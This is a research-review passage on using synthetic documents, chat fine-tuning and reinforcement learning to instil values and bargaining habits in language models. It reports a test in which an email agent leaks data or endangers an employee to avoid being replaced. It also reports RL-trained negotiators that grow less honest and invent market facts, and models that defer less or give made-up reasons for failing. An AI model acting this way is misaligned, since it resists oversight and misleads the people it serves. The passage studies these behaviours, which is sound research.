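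Many rewards that don't directly score bargaining may still affect it. A shopping agent that earns reward for every completed purchase, whatever the price, can succeed by haggling patiently or by accepting the first offer. Accepting is easier and never ends in a failed deal. If RL favours the easier route, as it seemed to in the dispatch experiment, the agent's concession rate will rise.

RL that rewards fair dealing is the most likely to reinforce the effects of documents with the same message, as harmlessness RL did for Anthropic. Rewarding fair dealing might also have broad effects without any documents. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding good conduct in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

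However, documents may add little when the reward already covers a behaviour. In the dispatch experiment, supervised examples alone taught models the charter rules they demonstrated, and the documents helped only with the rules the examples left out. If a grader scores only the final price of a negotiation, the grader will mostly determine the split, and the documents are more likely to affect how the model negotiates, including how quickly it concedes.

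## Documents that decide what a model learns from the same examples

A model can often learn different things from the same example conversations. One trained to say that it prefers cream cheese to Brie might have learned to favour cheap things, American things or just cream cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes how several goals can be consistent with a model's behaviour in training, so that in a new setting the model may competently pursue one that its developers did not intend. Training the model first on documents that explain the reason for a behaviour might determine what it learns from the examples.

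### The same cheese, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues tested this idea with two model specs, which are written descriptions of how a developer wants its model to behave. Both specs listed the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by affordability and the other by American values. The researchers trained one Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second. They then fine-tuned both models identically, on data that included chats in which the assistant states its cheese preferences.

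The two models generalised differently on topics unrelated to cheese. The affordability model preferred cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the intended value less often.

This result has proved hard to reproduce. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, rebuilding the parts of the data and scoring code that were not public. Documents that praise American things might make a model pro-American without any help from the cheese, so they calculated how much the two kinds of training add to each other:

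(both) − (chats only) − (documents only) + (neither)

Suppose a model gives the pro-American answer 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 52% with the chats alone, 60% with the documents alone and 75% with both. The chats then add 2 points without the documents and 15 points with them. The difference, 13 points, is how much the documents increase the chats' effect. Across six models and two values, this difference was clearly above zero in six of the twelve cases, marginally so in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama, the model in the original experiment, it was 16 points for American values and −4 for affordability, though the −4 could be chance. For Mistral Nemo, it was 1 point for American values and 20 for affordability. Each case was a single training run.

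### Fair shares or low cost

The effect was much larger in the same researchers' ship-dispatch experiment, where the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest in every fine-tuning example. That experiment is also closer to bargaining because the charter's rule is about fair shares, with each job going to the qualified crew that has had the fewest jobs that year.

The model that followed the charter 90% of the time when the two rules disagreed was one of three copies of GLM-4.5-Air trained on different documents and then on the same examples. The copy trained on documents about cost-minimising dispatchers followed the charter 5% of the time, and the copy trained on unrelated text did so 37% of the time. The examples alone therefore produced an intermediate rate, and the relevant documents moved it most of the way to 0% or 100%.

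The documents had no effect on small models. Gemma 3 4B chose the cheapest crew about 80% of the time whichever documents it had trained on. Gemma 3 12B showed no effect with a million tokens of documents but a large one with 50 million. At 50 million, the copy trained on the charter documents followed the charter 65% of the time, compared with 12% for the copy trained on the cost documents. A null result from a small model or a small set of documents would therefore be weak evidence about whether documents can change how a larger model bargains.

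An analogy with probability suggests why just 164 examples favouring the cheapest crew could undo the effect of the charter documents. In this analogy, the charter rule and the cost rule are rival explanations of the examples. The documents set the initial odds between them, and each example multiplies those odds by how much likelier it is under one rule than under the other. Examples that fit both rules equally well leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. But if the documents favour the charter rule by 1,000 to 1 and each conflicting example is twice as likely under the cost rule, ten conflicting examples are enough to cancel the documents' effect, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly.

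The cost documents partly counteracted examples that favoured the charter's crew. With 164 such examples, the copy trained on cost documents followed the charter 38% of the time, compared with 77% for the copy trained on unrelated text. Most of the documents' effect disappeared when a tenth of the examples favoured the charter and another tenth favoured the cheapest crew.

### From conversations to agents

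Li and colleagues also applied their method to a more serious problem, using a test much like the blackmail scenario from Kutasov and colleagues. A company's email agent can try to avoid being replaced by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec explains why fear of being shut down distorts judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were much simpler than the test. Each was a single question with an answer that followed the spec, and in some versions the answer included written reasoning.

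Baines and colleagues later re-measured the models that Li and colleagues had released. The table gives the percentage of harmful actions.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

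On Qwen2.5, neither the documents nor the fine-tuning came close to this result alone. On Qwen3, fine-tuning with written reasoning produced most of the gain, and adding documents contributed only about 3 points when re-measured. The documents also helped when the examples contained no reasoning. On both models, training on documents and then on plain answers worked better than training on answers with reasoning but no documents.

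The method can reduce the number of examples a developer needs. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same rate of harmful actions. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. However, with a large number of reasoning examples, fine-tuning Qwen3 without the documents did as well as combining the two, and both brought the rate of harmful actions close to zero. Li and colleagues suggest that the documents' advantage may not last under extensive training in reasoning. These curves come from one training run each.

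Models trained on both documents and fine-tuning examples were also more resistant to contrary examples than the dispatch models were. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with ones that went against the spec, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with documents and from 44% to 65% without. With 20% contrary answers, the model with documents was back at its original 67%. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only at 80% contrary answers. The dispatch models were probably less resistant because their other examples fit two rules equally well, while the other examples here clearly supported the spec.

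Both Qwen models had already gone through post-training when they were trained on the documents, so this part of the work is closer to Kutasov and colleagues' training of Claude on constitution documents than to the cheese experiment. Google DeepMind has since adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

Documents about bargaining could state a rule alone ("split the surplus evenly"), give a reason for it, or add more detailed rules for special cases. Li and colleagues compared these options using three specs with the same five core rules. One stated the rules alone, one explained the values behind them, and one broke each rule into many subrules. The last two specs were equally long, and all three had the same amount of training data.

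Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful actions. They also reduced how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5, this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

Khursheed and colleagues found no such benefit from reasons. Their three constitutions led to similar behaviour even before RL rewarded breaking the rules. After that RL, the model whose rules came with a reason argued its way around the rule against harm about as often as the others. It had still learned the reason, since it cited American interests when asked to explain its choices.

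The quality of the reasons may explain the disagreement. In the constitution with reasons, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason fits poorly with a case like refusing to help a burglar, and it gives little guidance on what counts as harm. Li and colleagues gave reasons that addressed the same temptations that appeared in the test. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution, so they could have missed a modest effect. For bargaining, the comparison suggests choosing reasons that settle the cases a negotiator is likely to face, rather than general praise of fairness.

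Documents can also affect which features of the examples spread to other situations. O'Brien and colleagues used documents that described a "quarantine mode" and fine-tuned models with that mode switched on. The fine-tuning examples gave risky advice in a distinctive style, such as German, verse or Shakespearean English. Outside the mode, the models still showed the style to some degree, but much less of the tendency to give bad advice. Explaining the behaviour in the fine-tuning prompts worked better than explaining it in documents. A developer with transcripts of courteous but ruthless negotiators might use either method to teach a model their courtesy while limiting how far their ruthlessness spreads.

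### What an even split could teach

Nobody has tried this with negotiation, so the following example is hypothetical. A developer fine-tunes a model on transcripts in which two firms divide the profit from a joint project. Both firms have invested the same amount, and both lose money each day the deal is delayed. Each opens by asking for slightly more than half, and in the second round they agree on 50% each.

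The model could learn to divide equally. It could also learn to settle quickly, with 50% as the first number both sides would accept. Or it could learn to follow local custom, because partners in this trade share profits in proportion to what they put in, which here means half each. All three lessons fit every transcript. The table shows what each would lead the model to do in new situations. In the last two situations, both sides again put in equal amounts, and the final one is set in a trade where extreme opening demands are normal.

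| Lesson | The model's side put in 80%, and the other side offers it 40% | Delay costs nothing, and the other side offers 45% | The other side opens by demanding 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide equally | Holds out for 50% | Holds out for 50% | Asks for 50% and does not move |
| Settle quickly | Accepts 40% | Accepts 45% | Asks for 50%, then meets the demand halfway and takes 30% |
| Match local custom | Holds out for 80% | Holds out for 50%, at the usual pace | Demands 90% as well, then comes down to 50% over several rounds |

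The final split distinguishes all three lessons only in the case with unequal contributions. When the other side demands 90%, a model that divides equally and one that follows custom both end up with half. If each side gets nothing without a deal, the model that follows custom concedes 40 of the 90 points between its opening demand and its reservation value, or 44%, which over eight rounds is a concession rate of about 5.6% per round. The model that divides equally concedes nothing, so a test that recorded only the final split would miss the difference.

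The prediction for bargaining when delay costs little depends on whether the model has learned a reason along with the rule. If it has learned only to settle quickly, it accepts an offer of 45%. If it has learned to settle quickly because delay is costly, it should keep bargaining when delay costs nothing, and might even hold out for more than half.

The developer could favour one lesson by first training the model on documents that explain the even splits. AI agents might divide profits equally in one set because neither side could have earned them alone, in another because a quick deal saves both sides money, and in a third because it is customary in their trade. If the dispatch result carries over, three models trained on different documents but the same transcripts would behave alike in ordinary deals and differ when one partner had contributed more than the other.

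The transcripts would need careful checking, though. A real archive is likely to include deals in which the larger investor took more or a patient firm held out, and a few percent of these might outweigh the documents. Omissions in the transcripts can also be a problem. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about an invented version of Python, then fine-tuned models on programs that used only half of its unusual rules. The largest model's use of the other half fell from 75% to 50%, and a smaller model's from 48% to 9%. If the documents describe both a split and a concession rate but the transcripts show only final terms, fine-tuning might weaken what the model learned about the concession rate.

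A developer who can write transcripts for the disputed cases may not need documents, just as the dispatch models didn't need them for rules that the examples demonstrated. Documents are more useful for situations that nobody thought to demonstrate, and bargaining has many of these. They work best when the post-training examples agree with them.

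## Documents compared with chat examples as a way to instil a value

A developer who wants to instil a value could use either documents or example conversations instead of combining them. Two groups have compared these methods by training copies of the same model on each. One found documents far more effective, and the other found conversations more reliable.

### Compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on roughly 3,000 synthetic documents and another on a similar number of short chats. They chose compassion for animals as the value to instil partly because ordinary training rarely addresses it, which makes the effect of added data easier to see. Concession rates probably have the same advantage.

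The documents were policy memos, research abstracts, news articles and the like. They present concern for animals as a beneficial practice of competent institutions, without ever instructing the reader to care about animals. Their template also includes the claim that AI assistants with the usual training in helpfulness and honesty come to care about other species on their own. In the chats, a user asks about an animal, for instance whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to be treated cruelly, and the assistant gives a compassionate answer. These answers averaged 74 tokens.

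The test, called ANIMA, has 26 questions, such as how a city could relocate a colony of foxes. A judge model marks each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether the answer considers the animals' interests or admits uncertainty. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested both models again after training them further on ordinary chat data unrelated to animals.

| Ordinary examples added afterwards | Documents | Chats | Difference |
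|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The scores don't support the claim, made by Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) in a summary of the study, that values taught by documents are substantially more durable than those taught by chats. The document model lost 29 points over the first 2,500 examples, while the chat model lost nothing. The remaining gap then closed because the chat model gained 10 points from examples unrelated to animals. Its original score of 40.4% may therefore reflect a poor style of answering as much as a lack of compassion. A model trained on 74-token answers probably gives short answers, which leave little room for the considerations being scored.

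The paper gives no score for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before either kind of training, so it is unclear whether the chats helped. On a different test, Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* reports 0.555 for the untrained model and 0.723 after training on 3,000 synthetic documents.

The documents still had an effect after their lead over chats had disappeared. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also trained a control model on documents about urban density, generated in the same way. After 5,000 ordinary examples, the model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%. Both results make sense if the chats also had a lasting effect, which became visible once ordinary training had improved the model's answers.

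The animal documents also seemed to increase concern for people. The model trained on them scored higher than the control on compassion towards humans, both before and after later fine-tuning. The evidence is thin, though, because only about five questions covered this and the models often strayed off topic. On some questions this model also deferred less to people, although a standard test of corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction) showed no change. Reduced deference to the client would be a serious side effect in a negotiating agent.

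In a separate experiment, documents that described AI assistants as compassionate worked better than documents about animal welfare that never mentioned AI. Documents about how AI agents bargain may likewise work better than documents about how people bargain.

### Which later training erodes the value

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, the same group (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) then varied the later training. Their starting Llama model, trained on 3,000 animal documents, scored 60.2% on 30 English questions from a larger version of ANIMA. Its score fell to 35.7% after training on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness. After training on 5,000 coding examples instead, it scored 65.2%, a change that could be chance. Some of the drop after helpfulness training may be a general loss of ability, because that model also did worse on control questions, where concern for sentience is out of place.

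Reinforcement learning used fewer examples but lowered the score more. With 1,500 prompts, the score fell to 15.4% when the prompts were about helpfulness and to 30.3% when they were about coding. The two runs used different reward models, so the difference between them is hard to interpret. Coding RL halved the score even though it had nothing to do with animals.

### What 26 questions can show

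Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran the test 30 times per model, which reduces the standard error to about 0.3 points. That figure covers chance variation in the answers to these 26 questions, but not the choice of questions, which matters more. In the follow-up's comparisons on 30 questions, the 95% margins of error were ±8 to 10 points. If the margins here are similar, the documents' initial 36-point lead is real, the 6-point lead after later training may be due to chance, and the 11-point lead over the urban-density model is borderline.

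The test may also favour the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh developed the questions alongside their document experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and judged the answers, and it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing. When three models generated documents from the same template, the score was 46.7% with Gemini's documents, 38.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% with Grok 4 Fast's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that Gemini wrote better documents, but the same pattern would appear if the judge favoured its own style.

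The largest problem with the animal study's comparison is that the document model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the chat model from 0.19 million, about 27 times fewer. This is partly because the chat model trained only on the assistant's replies, which is standard practice. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic chats implanted false facts as effectively as documents when the model trained on both sides of the chat, but less effectively when it trained on the replies alone. The animal study is therefore good evidence that a few thousand documents can change what a small model says about animals, but weak evidence that documents are better than an equal amount of good chat data.

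### Traits for Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed traits it wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have and taught them through both documents and chat examples, adapting model spec midtraining. The documents were forum threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a Gemini with these traits. The chats were single exchanges in which a user asked for advice on a difficult matter. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote each reply with the relevant trait in its instructions, then revised it in a separate conversation.

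The team deliberately chose tests unlike the chats. In one, the model plays a therapist whose client describes increasingly severe delusions and wants agreement. In another, an auditor tries over five turns to make the model violate a trait. The other two give an agent a reason to break constraints or leak information. Training on chats improved results on all four tests, though some gains were small. Training on documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the chats' effect.

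The documents were much harder to get right than the chat examples. The team spent weeks without a positive result, and early attempts often severely damaged the model's capabilities. Starting from a pretrained model seemed to help, because training a finished assistant on documents can make it lose the ability to chat or use software tools. This damage can also be mistaken for the intended trait. A model that can no longer use a tool may make up a reason for not using it, and a test may count this as a principled refusal. Similarly, a negotiating agent that can no longer submit a counter-offer could appear to be holding firm.

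The team also began planning each document in more detail, deciding which trait it would show, what Gemini would do and how the text would convey the reason. It did not test these changes separately, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

### Stating a value and acting on it

Google DeepMind asked the models open questions, such as "What are three important values?", to measure what they knew about the traits. Training on documents improved the answers much more than training on chats did. But the early document-trained models could name the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

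Baines and colleagues found a similar gap in their ship-dispatch models. After a few examples that favoured the cheapest crew, the model still endorsed its charter but chose the charter's crew much less often as that crew's price rose. Without those examples, price made little difference. A bargaining test should therefore vary the stakes, since a model might split $10 evenly but not $10,000.

Frontier models also often fail to apply a value unprompted. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book outings for users who never mentioned animal welfare. Random choices would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 19%. When the system prompt described a company that cares about animals, the rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The harmful option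 was always the closest match to the request, so the low scores partly reflect the models' tendency to give users what they asked for.

In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), models drove tractors and could swerve around an animal, which usually used two units of fuel. When the instructions said that morality would count towards the score, five of six reasoning models drove over fewer than 6% of the animals. Without that line, all six drove over at least 84%. Of the four models in both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the booking test and worst in the tractor test, so even a test of actions may not predict behaviour in another setting. Neither test included the document-trained Llama.

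### Offering to split everything

Google DeepMind also found that a model can apply a trait where it doesn't belong. The team wrote chats in which the assistant asks for clarification of vague requests, and the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable by itself, but too many of the requests needed clarifying.

Documents can cause the same problem. If too many have the form "if X, then Y", the model can predict the text just as well by learning "always Y". It needs examples where X is false to learn that the condition matters.

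If a developer writes thousands of documents in which AI agents meet the other side halfway, all set in real negotiations, the model may learn to offer a compromise whenever two figures differ. For example, when a customer offers a cinema $6 for a $12 ticket, the cinema's agent might propose $9 even though the price is fixed. When an employer refuses to pay $600 in wages that it owes, the worker's agent might suggest $300. Paying a debt creates no surplus to divide, so the agent would be giving away half of what its client is owed. The model might also propose a compromise on whether a patient consents to an operation.

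The developer could add documents in which an agent recognises a fixed price or a right and declines to bargain. The trait list that worked best for Google DeepMind also explained when not to follow a trait.

A model can learn at least some values without over-applying them. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model on chats that give weight to animal suffering. The model still answered normally on 60 coding and factual questions unrelated to that subject. A test of bargaining defaults needs a similar check, using cases where the default should not apply, such as posted prices, debts and legal rights.

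### Repeated patterns and ordinary data

Google DeepMind built a three-step check to find such problems before training. First, a language model reads batches of examples and lists the patterns that recur within each batch. The system then merges the lists, keeping only patterns that appear in more than one list. Finally, a separate grader for each remaining pattern counts how often it occurs in a larger sample.

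The check exposed a stock plot in the documents, in which a character criticises Gemini and then realises it was right. Documents about firm sellers could easily acquire a similar plot, in which an angry buyer later thanks the agent. A developer should also tally the numbers in the deals, which is easy when the documents state both reservation values. If the parties in most stories settle in the second round, the model may learn to do the same, even if the text presents patience as a virtue.

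Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering chat data for unwanted traits often works poorly. When the team removed chats that opened with emotional validation, the share of the model's replies that opened this way fell only from 26% to 20%. The wording of training text can also affect the values a model learns. In *Assert, don't describe* (2026), nine of ten linguistic features of passages on animal welfare significantly changed a small model's stance.

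Brazilek and Tidmarsh took the opposite approach to repetition, deliberately reusing phrases such as "welfare considerations" across many subjects to strengthen the association. Their test would hardly have penalised over-application, because nearly all its questions involve animals.

Mixing in ordinary data limits damage to the model's other abilities. Google DeepMind got better results when it combined the synthetic chats with the model's normal fine-tuning data than when it trained on the chats alone afterwards. Baines and colleagues mixed their documents with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.

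De la Fuente and Conmy found that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on the Claude-written answers from the model spec midtraining work lowered its score on a difficult science test. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts from the start restored most of the lost score and kept harmful actions rare. Adding them afterwards restored the score but weakened the trained behaviour. Answers written by Claude Sonnet didn't restore the score at all. Training on documents first, or mixing in Qwen's own answers, also made the trained behaviour more likely to persist through later unrelated fine-tuning than training on the Claude-written chats alone.

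### How both studies can be right

| | Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Chat examples | Short answers, 74 tokens on average | Answers that a stronger model wrote and revised |
| Main test of the value | What the model says in a single answer | What it does under pressure, over several turns or with tools |
| Training between the documents and the test | None for the 77% result | Chat fine-tuning |

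ANIMA tests which considerations a model mentions when giving advice. This is closer to Google DeepMind's questions about values than to its tests of behaviour. Documents also did better on those questions, and on recall in Anthropic's comparison. The studies agree more closely when models are compared after chat fine-tuning, which is when Google DeepMind tested its models. By that stage, the animal documents had lost most or all of their lead.

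The quality of the chats may explain some of the remaining disagreement. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box, and it did so on only 10% of other questions. This rose to 95% when each training answer began by stating the general rule, but it also rose to 63% when each began with an irrelevant sentence, which they cannot explain. Gemini may also respond unusually well to chats, since Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than RL.

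Documents seem better suited to teaching a model which prices are negotiable and what splits are customary, while chat examples seem more likely to change the offers it makes when bargaining. Documents will therefore probably do better in an experiment that asks the trained models what a fair split would be, but chat examples may do better in one that records the models' offers over ten rounds.

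## Training models directly on negotiation

A model that has learned a general value from chat examples still has to infer how that value applies to an offer. A developer can skip this step by having the model negotiate and rewarding it for the terms it gets. At least four groups published such experiments in 2026, and all four changed how their models bargain, but some changes were unwelcome.

### A lower opening offer

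In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on six negotiation games. In one, a buyer and a seller haggle over an item from the classified-advertising site Craigslist, and the buyer has a private target price below the listing price. The buyer's reward is 1 if it pays the target or less and 0 if it pays the listing price or runs out of time. Between those two prices, the reward falls proportionately as the price rises.

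RL alone failed in this game because the untrained model hardly ever opened below its target, so it never learned that this helps. Hua and colleagues therefore trained the model to imitate example negotiations before applying RL. After both stages, its average score had risen from 0.32 to 0.58, about the same as GPT-5.2's.

The table shows the buyer's average offers on a scale where 0 is its target and 1 is the listing price.

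| Training | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Imitation | −1.21 | −0.30 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Imitation, then RL | −1.48 | −0.73 | −0.22 | 0.01 |

In one negotiation, the listing price was $275 and the target $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250 and bought the item for $190.

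Hua and colleagues describe the trained buyer's concessions as slower, but they aren't slower as a share of its room to concede. If the listing price is the buyer's limit, the untrained buyer gave up 32% of its room between the first and second offers, and 43% by the fourth. The trained buyer gave up 30% and 60%. Its advantage came from starting much lower and from refusing bad counter-offers. (These averages are rough, because later offers come only from negotiations that lasted that long.)

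Bergemann and colleagues found something similar when they had five frontier models negotiate with one another. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. o3 then gave up 55% of its remaining room per round, the fastest rate of the five, but still took the largest share of the surplus, 77%. Training a model only to concede slowly might therefore do little to increase its share if it still opens close to its limit.

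In the other games, training made the models more selective about what they gave up. As job applicants, they secured their preferred workplace in about 70% of agreements, up from 39%. In a game about dividing camping supplies, the model conceded too much in 14% of games after RL, down from 17%, but in 29% after imitation alone. Hua and colleagues also counted phrases such as "final offer" and "non-negotiable" in four games, and these became more common in three. The share of messages containing them rose from 3% to 23% in the Craigslist game and from 2% to 43% in the job interviews, but stayed at 2% in a game about dividing books, hats and balls.

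### When no deal earns nothing

Imitation and RL can also have opposite effects. Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself, then trained them with RL against GPT-4.1. The models' prompts already included advice to open aggressively and pace their concessions, so the results reflect how well the models carried out that strategy more than how they negotiate by default.

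Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most cases, but it usually made them close fewer deals. The 14B seller's deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49%, counting only cases where a deal could benefit both sides. RL raised the rate to 99%, but the seller's share returned to about 40%, where it had been before any training.

When no price could suit both sides, the 8B seller made a deal 4% of the time before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after RL. Against o3-mini, which it had not met in training, the rate after RL was 6.5%. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward used in RL. Its main component is the model's share of the surplus if there is a deal, and 0 if there isn't. Selling below cost also earns 0, so a seller loses nothing by doing that instead of walking away.

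This explanation works for the 14B seller but not for the 8B buyer. After imitation, the 8B buyer made a deal with GPT-4.1 in about 70% of cases and took 41% of the surplus when it did, or roughly 28% of the available surplus overall. After RL it took 20% per deal, so it would have been worse off even if it had closed every deal. RL had reduced the buyer's overall share of the surplus, which this part of the reward was supposed to increase. The rest of the reward, worth up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points, was for correctly formatted actions and consistent offers. Those points may have outweighed the surplus in training, or the training may have gone wrong.

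RL also undid a more useful effect of imitation. Before training, the 8B buyer took just 1.8% of the surplus against o3-mini when its reservation value was in the lowest fifth, and much more when its reservation value was higher. Imitation raised that low share to 31.5% and made the buyer's share fairly even across price levels, which suggests it had learned to scale its offers to the item's value. After RL, the differences between price levels returned.

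### Profit and honesty

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a simpler reward, the trained agent's own share of the surplus. They trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer, as a seller, or as both at once, with two RL algorithms. The buyer learned to push the price down by 45% of the surplus, which would be $18 if the buyer's limit were $100 and the seller's were $60. Training the seller pushed the price up by 35% of the surplus with one algorithm and 47% with the other. In the 47% case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. Some of the seller's gain therefore came from the buyer's failure to keep to its own limit.

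The trained agents also became less honest, though the reward did not include honesty. GPT-5.2 rated each agent's statements about its own limit on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). Training lowered the score by 0.35 for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller. Even without this training, the five off-the-shelf models in the same study scored only 1.0 to 1.3 when they knew both limits and the other side didn't, which means they were usually misleading without quite lying.

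How much the agents' language changed is less clear. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' example, the trained and untrained agents write nearly the same bland pleasantries, and only the offers differ. The judge may have counted some extreme offers as misleading claims.

The Craigslist buyer trained by Hua and colleagues shows more direct evidence of deception. After the model was trained to imitate example negotiations, 30% of its messages referred to market prices or comparable items, up from 4%. The game contains no information about comparable items, so the model made some of these references up. It did so before any RL, so example negotiations can teach bluffing too. A developer could at least search the examples for invented facts before training on them.

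Training also taught the buyer to keep its target price private, which is easier to defend because most clients would want it. The untrained buyer mentioned that price in 53% of its messages, compared with 1% after imitation training. A reward for profit reinforces lying as much as discretion, so a developer who wants only discretion has to penalise lying separately.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by having it negotiate against itself, and it learned to settle on prices that favoured the seller. It also closed fewer deals than before training, which reduced the two sides' combined gain by up to 14% of the surplus.

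### Where the extra profit comes from

The total gain matters more when a contract has several terms, because each party can give way on terms it cares less about in return for terms it cares more about. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms. The seller's reward runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with −0.3 for no deal and small penalties for badly formatted or drawn-out negotiations. Accepting the worst contract therefore always scores higher than walking away, which would be a bad thing to teach a seller that could sell to other customers instead.

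Tabacof and Joglekar trained Gemma 4 models of four sizes and tested each in the same 1,152 negotiations against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. When all sizes used the same learning rate (how far each training step changes the model), the average score rose by 0.001 for the smallest model (2.3 billion parameters) and by 0.078 for the largest (31 billion). Tripling the learning rate helped the small models most. The 4.5B model's gain rose from 0.023 to 0.089, with about half as much training. A small model that fails to learn negotiation may need different settings. They trained each model only once, and the two smallest have a different architecture, so the pattern across sizes is tentative.

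At the lower learning rate, 93% of the 31B seller's extra profit came from the buyer, and their combined gain barely changed. At the higher rate, the buyer's loss accounted for only 48% of the extra profit, and the combined gain rose. The reward was identical in both cases, so the reward alone doesn't determine whether a model learns to take more from the other side or to find better trades.

The 31B seller also named specific terms in its first message more often, going from 26% of the time before training to 75% after training at the lower rate and almost always at the higher one. This change resembles the Craigslist buyer's lower openings, but Tabacof and Joglekar did not test whether the new openings caused the higher profits.

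Some of what a model learns may work only on particular opponents. Tabacof and Joglekar trained another 2.3B seller at ten times the original learning rate, and its average score rose by 0.050. Most of that gain came from negotiations with GPT-5.6-Terra, and the seller's training opponents had also been GPT models. Its messages also deteriorated, and 92% of them contained fragments of code. Testing against GPT buyers alone would have overstated this seller's performance.

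### Choosing the preference first

A reward for profit trains a model to get as much as its opponent will allow. A developer who wants a particular split can instead write down a preference, calculate the choices that follow from it and train the model on those choices. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o. Their starting point is a formula for how much an agent values a strategy:

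value = (1 − κ) · own payoff + κ · own payoff if the other side used the same strategy − α · shortfall − β · excess

The shortfall is how much less the agent gets than the other side, and the excess is how much more it gets. All quantities are averages over what the agent expects the other side to do. Economists call α envy and β guilt, while κ is the weight on what would happen if everyone acted as the agent does. Lu and colleagues trained one agent to be purely self-interested, with all three weights at 0, and another to be moral, with κ at 0.5 and the other two at 0.

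The training examples came from a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. In one example, both players get 81 if both cooperate and 38 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the other gets 90. Lu and colleagues gave both agents the average expectations of people in an earlier experiment, who thought that others would return cooperation 28% of the time and cooperate after a defection 11% of the time. The self-interested agent's choices then follow in three steps:

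1. Moving second after the other player has cooperated, it compares 81 with 90 and defects. After a defection, it compares 34 with 38 and defects again.
2. Moving first, it expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so it cooperates.
3. The training example gives this reasoning in full, followed by the three choices.

Each agent learned from 400 such examples with different payoffs. In most of them, the target preference led to a different choice than rival preferences such as altruism would, so that the examples would not fit several preferences at once.

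The training worked fairly well in this game. When the other player had already cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time before training. The self-interested agent never cooperated, and the moral agent cooperated 89% of the time.

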